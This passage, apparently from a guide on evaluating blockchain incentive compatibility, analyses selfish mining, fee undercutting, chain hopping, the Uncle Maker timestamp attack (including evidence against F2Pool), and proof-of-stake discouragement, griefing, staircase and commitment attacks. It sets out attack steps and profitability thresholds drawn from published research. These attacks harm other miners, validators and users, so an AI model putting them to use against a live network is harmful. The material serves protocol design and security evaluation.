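The threshold applies only to this strategy, so a pool below it might still profit from another. Freedom to Tinker (2013), a technology blog, pointed out soon after the paper appeared that nobody had proved that following the protocol was the most profitable choice for pools below one third. Researchers later used a computer to find the optimal strategy, which is profitable above about 32.9% of the mining power when the pool loses every tie.

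### One attacker, a fixed hash share and a stable price

The model assumes that one pool withholds blocks and everyone else follows the protocol. This is enough to test for incentive compatibility, since a single profitable deviation refutes it. The model is less useful for predicting what happens next, because the pool's success changes the other miners' incentives.

At α = 0.35 and γ = 0, each pool member earns 4.7% more than its fair share. At α = 0.40 the pool gets 48.4% of the accepted blocks, so members earn 21% more than their fair share and everyone else earns 14% less. Miners who maximise income would join, and existing members would welcome them, because each member's income rises as the pool grows. Eyal and Sirer conclude that the pool would grow towards a majority. In 2013 some pools had more than a quarter of the computing power, and at times one had more than a third.

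This forecast could fail if enough miners refuse to join on principle, though Eyal and Sirer expect few to do so. The formula also holds only if the other miners publish their blocks immediately, so it would no longer apply if a second pool started withholding. *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* (2019) addresses that case.

The formula also counts income in coins, while miners pay for electricity in ordinary money. Bahrani and Weinberg write that selfish mining leaves a pattern of orphaned blocks that network delays can't explain. If users noticed, the coin's price might fall. A fall of 4.5% would cancel the gain for the pool with 35% of the power, and a fall of 17% would cancel it for a pool with 40%.

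This may deter a pool just above the threshold, but a designer shouldn't count on it. Bahrani and Weinberg also construct a variant whose orphaned blocks look like the result of slower connections, and it is profitable for a miner with 38.2% of the mining power.

### When fees replace the subsidy

Eyal and Sirer treat every block as equally valuable. As the subsidy shrinks, a block's value will depend more on the fees that have built up since the previous block. *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues, 2016) studies the extreme case in which fees are miners' only income. Its model assumes that fees arrive at a steady rate, every block has room for all waiting transactions, and messages arrive instantly.

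Selfish mining earns slightly more when miners are rewarded with fees instead of a fixed subsidy. For a pool with a third of the mining power that loses every tie, their formula gives 34.0% of the fees, compared with 33.3% of the blocks under a fixed subsidy. The pool wins the same fraction of blocks in both cases, but some of its blocks carry more fees. For example, a pool with a tenth of the power and a very long lead takes about ten times the normal interval to find its next block, so that block collects about ten intervals' worth of fees.

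Under a fixed subsidy, selfish mining becomes profitable only after the difficulty falls. When fees are the only income, it can be profitable immediately, because an orphaned block's transactions go into a later block and someone still collects their fees. This removes the delay in which other miners might notice and respond.

A pool can earn more by checking a block's fees before deciding whether to hide it. A block found seconds after the last one contains almost no fees, so hiding it risks almost nothing. A block found after an hour is worth about six ordinary ones, so the pool should publish it at once. Carlsten and colleagues calculate the best fee cutoff for each hash share. At α = 1/3 and γ = 0, the pool's income rises to about 38% of all fees. With the right cutoff, the strategy is profitable for a miner of any size, however badly connected, so the one-third threshold no longer applies.

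#### Undercutting

Fees also give miners a way to deviate without withholding blocks. Suppose the newest block collected 100 coins in fees and only 5 coins in fees remain unclaimed. A miner who extends that block earns 5, but one who builds a replacement for it can take 55 and leave 50 for the next miner. The two blocks are then tied, and a miner who cares about income will extend the one that leaves more fees unclaimed. Carlsten and colleagues call miners "petty compliant" if they mine on a longest chain and publish immediately but break ties in their own favour.

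Whether this undercutting pays depends on y, the fraction of miners who always extend the block they saw first. Let X be the fees waiting and Y the fees in the newest block, each averaging 1. An undercutter compares the two:

- If X is larger, it extends the chain and collects X.
- If Y is larger, it replaces the newest block, taking just under Y. It gets paid only if the next block comes from a miner who breaks ties by income, which has probability 1 − y.

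Each case adds 3/4 to expected income before the risk is included. With the risk included, the total is 3/4 + 3/4 × (1 − y). A miner who always extends the chain earns 1, so undercutting is more profitable when y is less than 2/3.

In simulations where many small miners all adapted but could use only simple rules, undercutting became steadily more aggressive. Carlsten and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when miners have a wider choice of strategies, but in that equilibrium miners deliberately leave out some transactions and the backlog keeps growing. The proof assumes that each miner is negligibly small and replaces at most the newest block.

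Miners would also have a reason to switch off their machines just after each block, when there are no fees to collect but electricity still costs money. These pauses would halve the network's effective computing power if it had as many machines as a fixed reward of the same average size could support.

#### How much of this applies now

According to MIT Media Lab's *Bitcoin Security in Absence of Block Rewards*, the 2016 study by Carlsten and colleagues considered only one pattern of fees. They chose steady fees to show that the problems arise even without sudden jumps. Their assumption that blocks have unlimited room matters more. If fee-paying transactions are always waiting, the next block can be valuable as soon as the last one appears, which weakens the incentive to undercut. Of 1,000 consecutive blocks they examined in July 2016, 702 were full.

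Fees are not expected to be miners' only income until around 2140, according to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), but they can already exceed the subsidy for short periods. In August 2024 a service called Babylon opened on Bitcoin with a cap on deposits, and users rushed to deposit. Fees jumped from 0.14 bitcoins in one block to 9.52 in the next and stayed high for seven blocks, during which the subsidy made up a quarter of miners' income.

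*Selfish mining under general stochastic rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) combines the subsidy, steady fees and occasional windfalls of this kind in one model. With all three, the cutoff strategy became profitable at a hash share about 22% lower than with the subsidy alone, so a threshold of one third would fall to about 26%.

Bahrani and colleagues also had to change the payoff from a share of accepted blocks to income per unit of time. Block share is a good measure of income when the total paid out per day is fixed. But some income doesn't grow in proportion to the time between blocks, and some disappears if nobody claims it quickly, as when a price gap between two exchanges closes. Withholding then changes the total as well as how it is divided.

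### A different rule for forks

Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, dispute the usual conclusion that Bitcoin mining can't be an equilibrium once a miner is large enough. They keep Bitcoin's blocks, rewards and longest-chain record, and change only what miners do when they see a fork. Under their rule, "inertial mining", miners extend the public chain as usual. If a rival branch appears, they stay on their own branch until the rival is at least I blocks longer, where I is fixed in advance. They prove that if every miner has less than half the hash power, this is an equilibrium for a large enough I. Each miner then earns a share of the rewards equal to its share of hash power, as Nakamoto intended.

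Selfish mining stops working under inertial mining. Suppose I = 6 and a pool with a third of the mining power hides two blocks, then releases them when the other miners find one. Under Nakamoto's rule, the others would all switch to the pool's branch, but under inertial mining they stay on their own because the pool's branch is only one block longer. The pool has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of ever extending its lead from one block to six. If it fails, it loses every block on its branch.

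The result applies to a network where all the other miners already use the new rule, and it doesn't show how to get there. Other equilibria also exist. Mueller-Frank and colleagues show that if every miner extended only its own blocks, nobody could gain by switching alone, and the largest miner would end up with the whole chain even with less than half the mining power. They consider this unrealistic, since the other miners would leave and the currency would probably collapse. If one miner has more than half the power, every equilibrium gives it almost all the blocks.

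Mueller-Frank and colleagues have not calculated how large I must be, though they expect a practical value to be enough unless some miner has very close to half the mining power. Their model also has no network delays, so forks occur only when someone deviates, whereas delays on a real network cause accidental forks. With I = 6 and the miners split evenly between two branches, one branch would take an average of 36 blocks, or about six hours, to get far enough ahead. They suggest settling one-block forks at random instead, and believe that their proof would still hold.

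## Follow the payoff through the protocol's own adjustments

A selfish mining pool that has 35% of the computing power and loses every tie ends up with 36.7% of the accepted blocks. This larger share raises the pool's income only after the difficulty falls. Until then, the pool earns less than it would by following the protocol. An evaluator who runs the strategy for a single adjustment period will therefore wrongly conclude that it is unprofitable.

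### Why there is no profit before the adjustment

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, prove that if the difficulty never changes, no strategy earns more than following the protocol. A miner's machines and the difficulty determine how many blocks it finds per hour, so hiding blocks doesn't increase that number, and it doesn't reduce the electricity bill. A miner who publishes each block immediately already collects a reward for every block it finds, so no strategy can collect more.

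The proof assumes that a block's fees don't depend on the miner's strategy. This is false when fees accumulate while miners search for a block, which is why Carlsten and colleagues found that withholding blocks can be immediately profitable without a block subsidy. The proof also assumes that miners earn only from their own blocks, which is untrue inside a mining pool.

With a fixed subsidy, the profit comes entirely from the adjustment rule, which estimates the network's computing power only from accepted blocks and so leaves out the work done on orphaned blocks.

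### Breaking even

Selfish mining runs in cycles. Each cycle begins when the pool has no hidden blocks and ends when it is back in that position. On average, the following happens in one cycle when γ = 0:

- All miners together find 1 + α(1 − α) + α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) blocks, which is 1.986 for α = 0.35.
- The chain gains 1 + α(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α) blocks, or 1.493.
- The pool loses α(1 − α)² blocks, or 0.148, because it loses a block only when it finds one and the others then find the next two.

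At the old difficulty, the network finds one block every ten minutes on average. Only 1.493 of the 1.986 blocks found per cycle enter the chain, so the chain grows at 1.493/1.986 = 0.752 of its normal rate. The pool finds 0.35 × 1.986 = 0.695 blocks per cycle and keeps 0.547, so its income drops from 0.350 to 0.547/1.986 = 0.276 blocks per ten minutes.

At that pace, the 2,016 blocks of the first period take 2,682 intervals, or 18.6 days instead of 14. The pool finds 939 blocks in that time and keeps 739, which is 200 fewer than it would have kept by following the protocol. At the current subsidy, those 200 blocks are worth 625 bitcoins.

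The difficulty then falls by 24.8%, and the chain returns to one block per interval. The pool's income rises to 0.276/0.752 = 0.3665 blocks per interval. This is 0.0165 more than its fair share, or 33.3 extra blocks per period. Recovering 200 blocks takes six periods, so the pool breaks even about 103 days after it started.

The 2018 paper's formula for the break-even time simplifies neatly. The number of further periods the pool needs after the first adjustment is

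(1 − γ)(1 − 2α) ÷ [α − (1 − γ)(1 − 2α)].

The denominator reaches zero exactly at Eyal and Sirer's threshold, so a pool barely above the threshold waits almost forever.

| Hash share α | Tie-breaking share γ | Blocks lost in first period | Blocks gained per later period | Further periods needed | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0 | 204 | 12.8 | 16 | 242 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 200 | 33.3 | 6 | 103 |
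| 0.40 | 0 | 169 | 169 | 1 | 34 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 15 | 3.7 | 4 | 71 |

The wait can be equally long when several miners withhold blocks. *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2021) finds that two selfish miners with 22% of the hash power each, slightly above the profitability threshold for such a pair, need 51 difficulty-adjustment periods, or 714 days, to become profitable.

#### Does the wait protect Bitcoin?

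Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, argue that the wait for a profit explains why nobody had mined selfishly, because no miner would accept weeks of losses on the assumption that conditions would stay the same. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, reply that Eyal and Sirer's strategy turns a profit in under eight weeks for a wide range of α and γ. Both can be right, since the wait is long only near the profitability threshold. It protects against a pool with 34% of the hash power much better than against one with 40%.

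Some miners can also withstand the early loss more easily than others. The pool with 35% loses 21% of its income during the first period, so it needs either a profit margin above that or savings. *On the profitability of selfish blockchain mining under consideration of ruin* (2020) accounts for the risk that the miner goes bankrupt before the gains arrive. If the pool loses its 200 blocks just before Bitcoin's subsidy halves, it has to make up the loss with blocks worth half as much, which takes about twelve periods instead of six.

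The other miners lose 27% of their income during the first period, and some might switch off their machines, which would prolong the slow period but increase the pool's share. After the adjustment, the others earn 97.5% of their usual income, so they have less reason to leave, and the lower difficulty may attract newcomers, which would reduce the pool's share. The 103-day figure is calculated as if no miners leave or join.

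A strategy that is better in the long run can take longer to pay off. Doger and Ulukus study a family of strategies in which the attacker builds a longer private branch before collecting the rewards. The best of these gives the attacker a larger final share than Eyal and Sirer's strategy, but it orphans more blocks along the way, so the attacker loses more at first and waits longer to profit. An evaluator who reports only the largest achievable share will miss the strategy that an impatient miner would choose.

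An attacker can avoid the wait by withholding blocks inside a mining pool. Pool members prove how much they are working by sending in near-misses, solutions that almost meet the target, and the pool divides its rewards accordingly. The attacker can send in near-misses but hide any full solution, releasing it only when someone outside the pool finds a block, to force a tie. Meanwhile it shares in the rewards for blocks that other members find, so its earnings are no longer limited to the blocks it finds itself. Doger and Ulukus find that this attack is profitable from the start for many combinations of attacker and pool size, especially when the pool is small.

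### Changing how often the difficulty adjusts

The pool's initial loss and the time it takes to break even are both proportional to the adjustment period. In 2020 Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin, reset its difficulty at every block using the previous 144 blocks, or about a day. With this sliding window, the difficulty begins to fall almost as soon as the pool starts withholding blocks. With α = 0.35 and γ = 0, the pool loses only about 5 blocks while the window fills and breaks even in less than four days. Its long-run share is still 36.7%. GreyWyvern's *Selfish Mining & Difficulty Adjustments*, the notes to an online simulator, also describes selfish mining on Bitcoin Cash as profitable almost immediately.

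A test on such a chain has to count the income that arrives after the withholding stops, as *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) does for Monero's sliding window.

A long adjustment period has its own weakness, because a miner can profit by leaving and coming back. Suppose the pool with 35% of the power spends one Bitcoin period mining Bitcoin Cash, which uses the same hash function. Bitcoin's chain runs at 65% of its normal speed, so the period takes 21.5 days, and the difficulty then drops by 35%. The pool returns, and the next 2,016 blocks take only 9.1 days. It finds 706 of them, compared with the 459 it would normally find in that time. The gain is α² × 2,016 = 247 blocks every two periods. The pool never earns less than it would by staying on Bitcoin, and it breaks no rule because it publishes every block at once. Miners who stay on Bitcoin gain equally in proportion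 to their power, while users get slow blocks for three weeks.

The calculation assumes that mining pays equally well on both chains and that the pool doesn't raise the difficulty on the chain it joins. A pool this large would sharply raise the difficulty on a much smaller network, so the gain is an upper limit. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco also claim that hopping between chains earns more than selfish mining at every hash share, but their proof omits a factor of α. With the factor restored, a pool with 40% of the power and γ = 0 earns 17.6% more than its fair share by hopping and 20.9% more by selfish mining. Doger and Ulukus also find that which strategy earns more depends on α and γ.

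A designer can't remove the incentives for both hopping and selfish mining by choosing the adjustment period's length alone. A short period leaves little to gain from hopping, but it makes selfish mining profitable within days.

#### Withholding every other period

*Selfish Mining Re-Examined* (Negy, Rizun and Sirer, 2020) simulates a miner who withholds blocks only until the difficulty falls, then follows the protocol. This strategy, called intermittent selfish mining, earned more in the simulations than following the protocol throughout when γ = 0 and the miner's hash share was above about 37%. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco later calculated the exact threshold as 36.5%.

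The accounts for one round are short. The withholding period lasts δ times as long as normal, where δ is the factor by which the chain slows (1.330 for α = 0.35). The next period lasts 1/δ. The miner receives its selfish share, R, of the first 2,016 blocks and its ordinary share, α, of the second. It gains if

R + α > α(δ + 1/δ).

For α = 0.35, the left side is 0.7165 and the right side is 0.7287. The pool loses 200 blocks in the first period and gains 175 in the second, so it ends each round 25 blocks behind. With α = 0.40, it loses 169 and gains 238, so it ends the round 69 blocks ahead after about 30 days. Continuous selfish mining would take a few days longer to break even.

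The two teams disagree about whether to call this pool profitable at that point. If it repeats the strategy, the next withholding period puts it 100 blocks behind again, and its balance stays positive only from the sixth period onwards. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco therefore count the strategy as profitable only once its balance can't fall below zero again, and accuse Negy and colleagues of misunderstanding profitability. But they concede that the miner can take its profit early by returning to the protocol. That is enough for an incentive test, because a pool that withholds for one period, follows the protocol for the next and then stops has gained from deviating.

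In the longer run, continuous selfish mining is more profitable than intermittent selfish mining wherever the intermittent strategy is profitable. Doger and Ulukus also analyse a smoother variant, in which the miner withholds blocks for half of each period. This halves both the first loss and the later gain, so the variant breaks even after the same number of periods as continuous selfish mining. Any lead these variants have over continuous selfish mining lasts at most about one period.

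### Timestamps are an input that miners control

An adjustment rule has to measure how long blocks took, and nodes rely on the times that miners write in their blocks. Bitcoin's timewarp attack exploits this reliance. The protocol can't demand exact times, partly because mining machines alter the timestamp as they search for a valid hash. Provoost (2024), in *Timewarp attack 600 second grace period*, explains that Corallo's first version of the fix for the attack allowed 600 seconds of slack because a popular pool server rejected work dated further ahead than that.

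Ethereum used proof of work until September 2022, with a block roughly every 13 seconds. It called its orphaned blocks "uncles" and paid a partial reward for many of them. From 2017 its difficulty rule took uncles into account, which closed much of the gap that selfish mining exploits in Bitcoin. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed a similar repair for Bitcoin in 2018. But Ethereum's rule also gave miners a reason to write false times. For a block whose parent had no uncles, the core of the rule was

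difficulty = parent's difficulty × [1 + (1 − ⌊gap ÷ 9⌋) ÷ 2,048],

where the gap is the number of seconds between the two timestamps and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A gap of 0 to 8 seconds raised the difficulty by about 0.05%, a gap of 9 to 17 seconds left it unchanged, and longer gaps lowered it. Nodes followed the branch with the greatest total difficulty. When two blocks competed for the same place, one dated 8 seconds after its parent therefore beat one dated 9 seconds after, whichever arrived first.

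#### The Uncle Maker attack

In *Uncle Maker*, Yaish, Stern and Zohar describe how a miner can turn this into an attack. Suppose block A has difficulty D, and a rival publishes block B on top of it 12 seconds later. Because the gap is between 9 and 17 seconds, B's difficulty is also D.

1. For the next nine seconds, the attacker ignores B and mines its own block on A, dated 8 seconds after A. This block has difficulty D × (1 + 1/2,048).
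2. If the attacker finds the block before anyone extends B, the nodes switch to it because it is slightly heavier. B becomes an uncle, and its producer loses the transaction fees.
3. If someone extends B first, or the nine seconds run out, the attacker goes back to mining on the main chain.

The attacker loses nothing by trying, because its odds of finding a block are the same as if it extended B. During those nine seconds, a miner extending B would have to date its block less than 9 seconds after B, so it would also face a difficulty of D × (1 + 1/2,048). After nine seconds, extending B becomes easier, so the attacker stops. Yaish and colleagues prove that the attacker finds as many main-chain blocks as before while the others lose some, so its share and expected income rise. Unlike selfish mining, this attack doesn't require a large pool or a long wait.

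#### The evidence against F2Pool

The same researchers searched Ethereum's public record for the attack and found that over two years F2Pool, then the second-largest Ethereum pool, produced no blocks dated a multiple of nine seconds after their parents. In August 2022, Yaish explained, as quoted by CryptoSlate, that whenever the gap reached the point where the difficulty was due to fall, F2Pool dated the block one second earlier. A true gap of 9 seconds became 8, and a gap of 18 became 17.

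Chance can't explain this. If blocks arrive at random every 13 seconds on average, about 7% of gaps should be multiples of nine. A pool that dated its blocks truthfully would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing 100 blocks in a row without such a gap, and a large pool mines far more than 100 blocks in two years. The difficulty rule also changes step at exactly the missing values, so an unrelated software quirk is unlikely. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that chronicles the cryptocurrency industry's failures, reports that F2Pool's co-founder Chun Wang replied within days and apparently acknowledged the conduct.

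Setting the timestamp of every such block a second earlier helps a pool win races that happen anyway. This is milder than going back to replace rivals' blocks, as in the three steps above, and the pattern doesn't show that F2Pool did that. Yaish and colleagues say the practice reduced the number of F2Pool's blocks that became uncles, and that another miner used a more aggressive version.

#### The 2025 extensions

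Nakamoto-JJ, in *Staircase Unrestricted Uncle Maker Attack*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, presents two stronger attacks. The first drops some of the conditions under which Uncle Maker works. The second also controls when the attacker releases blocks it has withheld. For a miner with 25% of the computing power, the expected share of rewards is:

| Strategy | Share of rewards |
|---|---|
| Following the protocol | 25% |
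| Uncle Maker, riskless version | 26.12% |
| First extension | 28.41% |
| Second extension | 33.30% |

Selfish mining would give the same miner only 19.5% of the accepted blocks if it lost every tie. The post also disputes the word "riskless", because a block with a false early date raises the difficulty of the blocks that follow, which reduces everyone's output, including the attacker's. By the post's measure, this loss is larger for the two extensions than for Uncle Maker, but the extra rewards outweigh it.

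The same team examined about 30,000 blocks from Ethereum's last weeks of proof of work in September 2022, and 10,000 each from Ethereum Classic and Ethereum PoW, two chains that kept proof of work, in October 2025. It flagged four pools as very likely manipulating timestamps, two on Ethereum Classic and one on each of the other chains. The timestamp gaps of all four pools show sudden surges or absences in particular ranges, which the researchers consider similar to the pattern their second extension would produce.

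This is good evidence that the four pools don't just record the time when they find a block. It is weaker evidence for a particular attack, because several strategies can produce similar patterns. An uncle that lost an accidental race looks the same on the chain as one that an attacker pushed out, so we can't tell from the chain how often these pools displaced rivals or how much they earned from it. The reward shares in the table come from theory and simulation, not from the pools' accounts. The pools that the researchers did not flag may also report false times, since a careful attacker could vary them to fill in the missing values.

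Ethereum's rules also required only that a block's timestamp be later than its parent's and not too far in the future, so dating a block one second early did not break them.

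## Test whether participants gain by shutting others out

In selfish mining and Uncle Maker, attackers push rivals' blocks off the chain by winning a race. A large enough group can exclude other participants without a race by ignoring their votes and blocks. Whether the group profits depends on what the protocol does with the rewards the excluded participants would have earned.

Suppose a proof-of-stake chain has 100 equal validators and divides 100 coins per round equally among those whose votes appear on the chain, so each earns 1 coin. A coalition of 60 then builds only on blocks that leave out the votes of 10 other validators. Because the coalition has a majority, its version of the chain wins. The protocol now divides the 100 coins among 90 validators, who get 1.11 each, and the coalition's income rises from 60 coins to 66.7. The 30 bystanders also earn more, so they have no financial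 reason to object. The protocol can't punish the coalition, because an ignored validator looks the same on the chain as one that is offline.

One repair is to pay everyone less when fewer validators vote. Let R be the pot, N the number of validators and M the number whose votes appear. In a rule that Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, analyses, each voter earns

(R ÷ N) × (M ÷ N).

With 90 votes on the chain, each voter earns 0.9 coins. The coalition's income falls from 60 coins to 54, the bystanders lose 3 coins between them, and the 10 excluded validators lose 10. The coalition loses by shutting others out, so the protocol passes the test if the evaluator stops here. Ethereum also scales its attestation rewards with participation.

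### Driving validators out

The coalition loses money only while its victims stay. The victims earn nothing on their locked deposits, so they have good reason to withdraw. Once they leave, all the remaining validators are voting, and the participation rule no longer lowers anyone's pay. The coalition's earnings then depend on how the protocol sets rewards for a smaller number of validators.

| Situation | Pay per voter | Income of the coalition of 60 |
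|---|---|---|
| All 100 validators vote | 1.00 | 60 |
| Coalition ignores 10; pot goes to the remaining voters | 1.11 | 66.7 |
| Coalition ignores 10; pay shrinks with participation | 0.90 | 54 |
| The 10 have left; total pot stays fixed | 1.11 | 66.7 |
| The 10 have left; total pot shrinks with the square root of N | 1.05 | 63.2 |
| The 10 have left; pay per validator stays fixed | 1.00 | 60 |

If the victims hold out for 100 rounds, the coalition loses 600 coins. With a fixed pot, it then earns 6.7 coins more per round than before the attack and recovers its loss in another 90 rounds.

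In what Buterin calls a discouragement attack, an attacker lowers other validators' income, even at some cost to itself, so that they drop out. The attacker may want the higher rewards for those who remain, or it may be preparing a cheaper attack on the chain. Suppose it starts with 51 of 100 validators and censors the rest until they leave. It can then withdraw its own validators one by one until only one is left. That validator controls the chain, so the attacker can reverse payments or censor users while risking 1 deposit instead of 51. It can cheaply reverse only blocks that became final after the others left.

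#### When a small attack pays

An attacker doesn't need to drive everyone out. It can interfere with a small fraction of votes, which is easier to pass off as network trouble, and wait for the least committed validators to leave. Buterin works out when this is profitable for an attacker with half of the stake. The result depends on three quantities:

- G is the griefing ratio, the loss to others divided by the attacker's own loss.
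- p describes the reward rule: pay per validator is proportional to N⁻ᵖ. A fixed pot has p = 1, fixed pay has p = 0, and Ethereum's square-root rule has p = 1/2.
- k is the percentage change in pay that moves the number of validators by 1%. A low k means that validators leave readily.

If the attack lowers each victim's pay by ε, it costs the attacker ε/G per validator. Some validators leave, and pay then rises for everyone who remains, including the attacker, by ε × p/(k + p). The attack is profitable if

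p/(k + p) > 1/G.

Under the participation rule, G is close to 3 for a small attack. If 50 of 100 validators ignore the vote of one other, the attackers together lose 0.5 coins, the victim loses 1 and the 49 bystanders together lose 0.49, so G is 2.98. If an attack instead costs each victim 9 coins and each attacking validator 3, and k = 1, the result depends on the reward rule. With a fixed pot, the departures return 4.5 coins to every remaining validator, so each attacker gains 1.5. With the square-root rule, they return 3 coins, and each attacker breaks even.

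Ethereum's reward curve is therefore at the boundary in this model, and the result depends on k, which nobody can measure before launch. If k is 1/2, the attacker gets back 4.5 coins from the departures under the square-root rule as well, and the attack is profitable. An evaluator should report the result for a range of k.

Buterin considers several defences, none of them perfect in his view. Raising pay per validator as more validators join would make these attacks very unprofitable, but small changes in people's willingness to stake would then cause large swings in the number of validators. Slowing withdrawals makes the attack take longer and cost more, and gives the community time to respond. A protocol could also let newcomers set a minimum number of validators at which they are willing to join. If 1,000 validators are active and five newcomers set minimums of 1,001, 1,003, 1,004, 1,004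 and 1,006, the protocol can admit the first four together but not the fifth. Victims could use this to return in large enough numbers to outvote the attacker.

### Griefing ratios on Ethereum

*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (George, 2023) describes the griefing ratio as a measure of how cost-effective sabotage is. The evaluator should calculate it separately for every duty the protocol pays for, because an attacker needs only one badly balanced duty to exploit.

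On Ethereum, the weakest ordinary duty is service in the sync committee. A block's proposer receives 1 unit for every 7 units that the committee members earn from the signatures in the block. If the proposer deliberately leaves out a signature, the two sides lose the following:

- The proposer loses its reward of 1 unit.
- The signer loses its reward of 7 units and pays a penalty of 7 more.

*Properties of issuance offsets and increased penalties under low/zero/negative issuance policies*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, lists an attack with a griefing ratio of 14 among the known attacks on the current protocol.

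Leaving out an ordinary attestation looks almost as cheap for the attacker. The voter misses rewards of 14 units for the source vote, 26 for the target vote and 14 for the head vote, and pays penalties of 14 for the source and 26 for the target, 94 units in total. The proposer loses a seventh of 54 units, or 7.7, so the griefing ratio is about 12.2. *Addressing systemic risks*, a discussion on the same forum, gives a slightly higher ratio, 12.5, because it counts the source vote as 26 units. It also warns against relying on such a ratio, because later proposers can include the missing vote and collect the reward. *Properties of issuance level*, another post there, explains that a single proposer can only guarantee that a validator loses the head vote. An attacker would have to propose five blocks in a row to make the validator lose the source vote as well. Nobody can include a sync-committee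 signature later, so its ratio of 14 applies in full.

The total damage can be small even when the ratio is high. Sync-committee duty carries only 2/64 of validators' rewards. If a group that proposes 20% of blocks censors all of a rival's signatures, the rival loses, over the long run, 20% × 4/64 = 1.25% of its income from the protocol. *Properties of issuance level* argues that a fairly small minority could still profit, as customers move from the censored staking service to the attacker's, but doesn't give the calculation. It also calls this profit too small and speculative to justify the risk of retaliation by the community, though it adds that Ethereum should save such retaliation for attacks by a majority.

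The imbalance is worse during the inactivity leak, when Ethereum stops paying rewards for attestations. A validator can then hold back its attestation for a few slots without losing anything, while the next proposer loses the reward for including it on time, so the griefing ratio is infinite. If the attacker is due to propose a block two to five slots later, it can include the attestation itself and collect the proposer's reward. Ethereum's designers removed attestation rewards during a leak to prevent discouragement attacks, but they left proposer rewards in place.

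Changes to rewards and penalties can cause the same problem. Some Ethereum researchers have suggested paying validators less and penalising missed duties more. If the protocol tripled the sync-committee penalty and left rewards unchanged, the griefing ratio would rise from 14 to 28. If it cut the proposer's reward to zero, the ratio would be infinite.

### Making validators pay for following the rules

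Attackers can also make votes worthless after validators have cast them. *Max Attestation Matters* (Zhang, Li and Duan, 2024) describes a "staircase attack" that does this to Ethereum validators who follow the protocol exactly. The attack exploits the source checkpoint that every vote has to name, which is the latest checkpoint backed by two thirds of the stake.

The attack can begin when one of the attackers proposes the first block of an epoch. From then on it repeats in every epoch:

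1. The attackers hold back their votes from the previous epoch, along with a block that contains them. Without those votes, that epoch's checkpoint appears to have too little support. Honest validators who vote in the first half of the current epoch therefore name an older checkpoint as their source.
2. Halfway through the epoch, the attackers release the hidden block. The newer checkpoint now has two thirds of the votes, and everyone adopts it.
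3. Nodes abandon the branch that lacks those votes. Proposers can no longer include votes that name the older source, so the validators who cast them pay the penalty for not voting.

The attackers can discard the votes of at most a third of all validators, because they need the votes of two thirds for the next checkpoint. If 296 of 1,000 validators are attackers and only two thirds of votes are counted, a successful vote earns 54 × 2/3 = 36 sixty-fourths of a base reward, and a discarded vote costs its validator 40 sixty-fourths.

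| Group | Validators | Result per validator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, vote discarded | 333 | −40 | −13,320 |
| Honest, vote counted | 371 | +36 | +13,356 |
| Attackers | 296 | +36 | +10,656 |

The honest validators' gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so on average they earn nothing. This is why the threshold is 29.6% (8/27) of the stake. The attackers earn a third less than usual and pay no penalties. Since each validator would normally earn 54 units per epoch, the honest validators together lose about 38,000 units per epoch and the attackers about 5,300, a griefing ratio of about 7. The attackers' share of the total stake also grows every epoch and could eventually exceed one third, the limit that Ethereum's security depends on.

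Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in day-long runs on a local network of 1,000 validators, using a modified version of Prysm, a widely used Ethereum program. With 296 attackers, honest validators lost all their income from voting. With 333, they lost almost 120% of it, so their deposits shrank. The formula predicts a loss of only about 104% with 333 attackers, so the experiment supports the threshold more strongly than the predicted size of the losses.

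The attack worked less well at Ethereum's real size. A block had room for 128 combined votes, but each epoch had 2,048 committees, and votes from different committees could not be combined. The last attacker's block therefore couldn't hold all of the withheld votes unless the network had 16,384 validators or fewer, and Ethereum had more than 900,000. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to withhold votes only from the last four slots of an epoch. Attackers with 33% of the stake would then have about an 80% chance of continuing the attack from one epoch to the next, and honest validators would earn 28.9% of their normal voting income.

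The team told the Ethereum Foundation in April 2023, and an upgrade in March 2024 made the attack much less likely to continue, though still possible. A new chain should test for this with the number of validators it expects at launch, because the limit on block contents that made the simple attack fail with 900,000 validators would not have stopped it with 10,000.

A single validator can use part of the same method. If it proposes the first block of an epoch, it can release the block late, after most of that slot's voters have named the wrong target. Ethereum replaces blocks that receive less than 20% of the slot's votes, so the attacker has to let about a fifth of the voters see the block in time. The other four fifths pay a penalty.

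### Threats that make others do the excluding

These attackers exclude rivals themselves. An attacker with far less stake can threaten other participants into doing it.

Ethereum pays for a head vote only if the next slot's block includes it and the vote names the correct block. The next proposer therefore decides whether each voter gets paid. Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, show how a single validator with the minimum deposit can exploit this. Suppose it is due to propose in slot 11. Before slot 10 begins, it commits publicly to including only votes for block 9, and none for the new block 10. A voter in slot 10 then faces these payoffs:

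| Voter's choice | Most others obey | Most others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for block 9, as instructed | Head reward | No head reward |
| Vote for block 10, as the protocol asks | No head reward | No head reward |

Voters never earn less by obeying than by refusing, and sometimes they earn more. If most voters obey, the attacker builds on block 9, block 10 becomes an orphan, and the attacker can take the valuable transactions it contained. Sarenche and colleagues estimate the average gain at 0.071 ether, about 170 euros in October 2024, which is 56% more than a normal block earns.

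The table also shows that the attack is weak if most voters refuse, because no single voter then gains by obeying, so refusal is an equilibrium too. An attacker who controls several upcoming proposers can remove that equilibrium by changing the payoffs. Large staking pools could resist by coordinating their votes, though Sarenche and colleagues construct a version of the attack that works against pools of any size if the attacker has enough validators.

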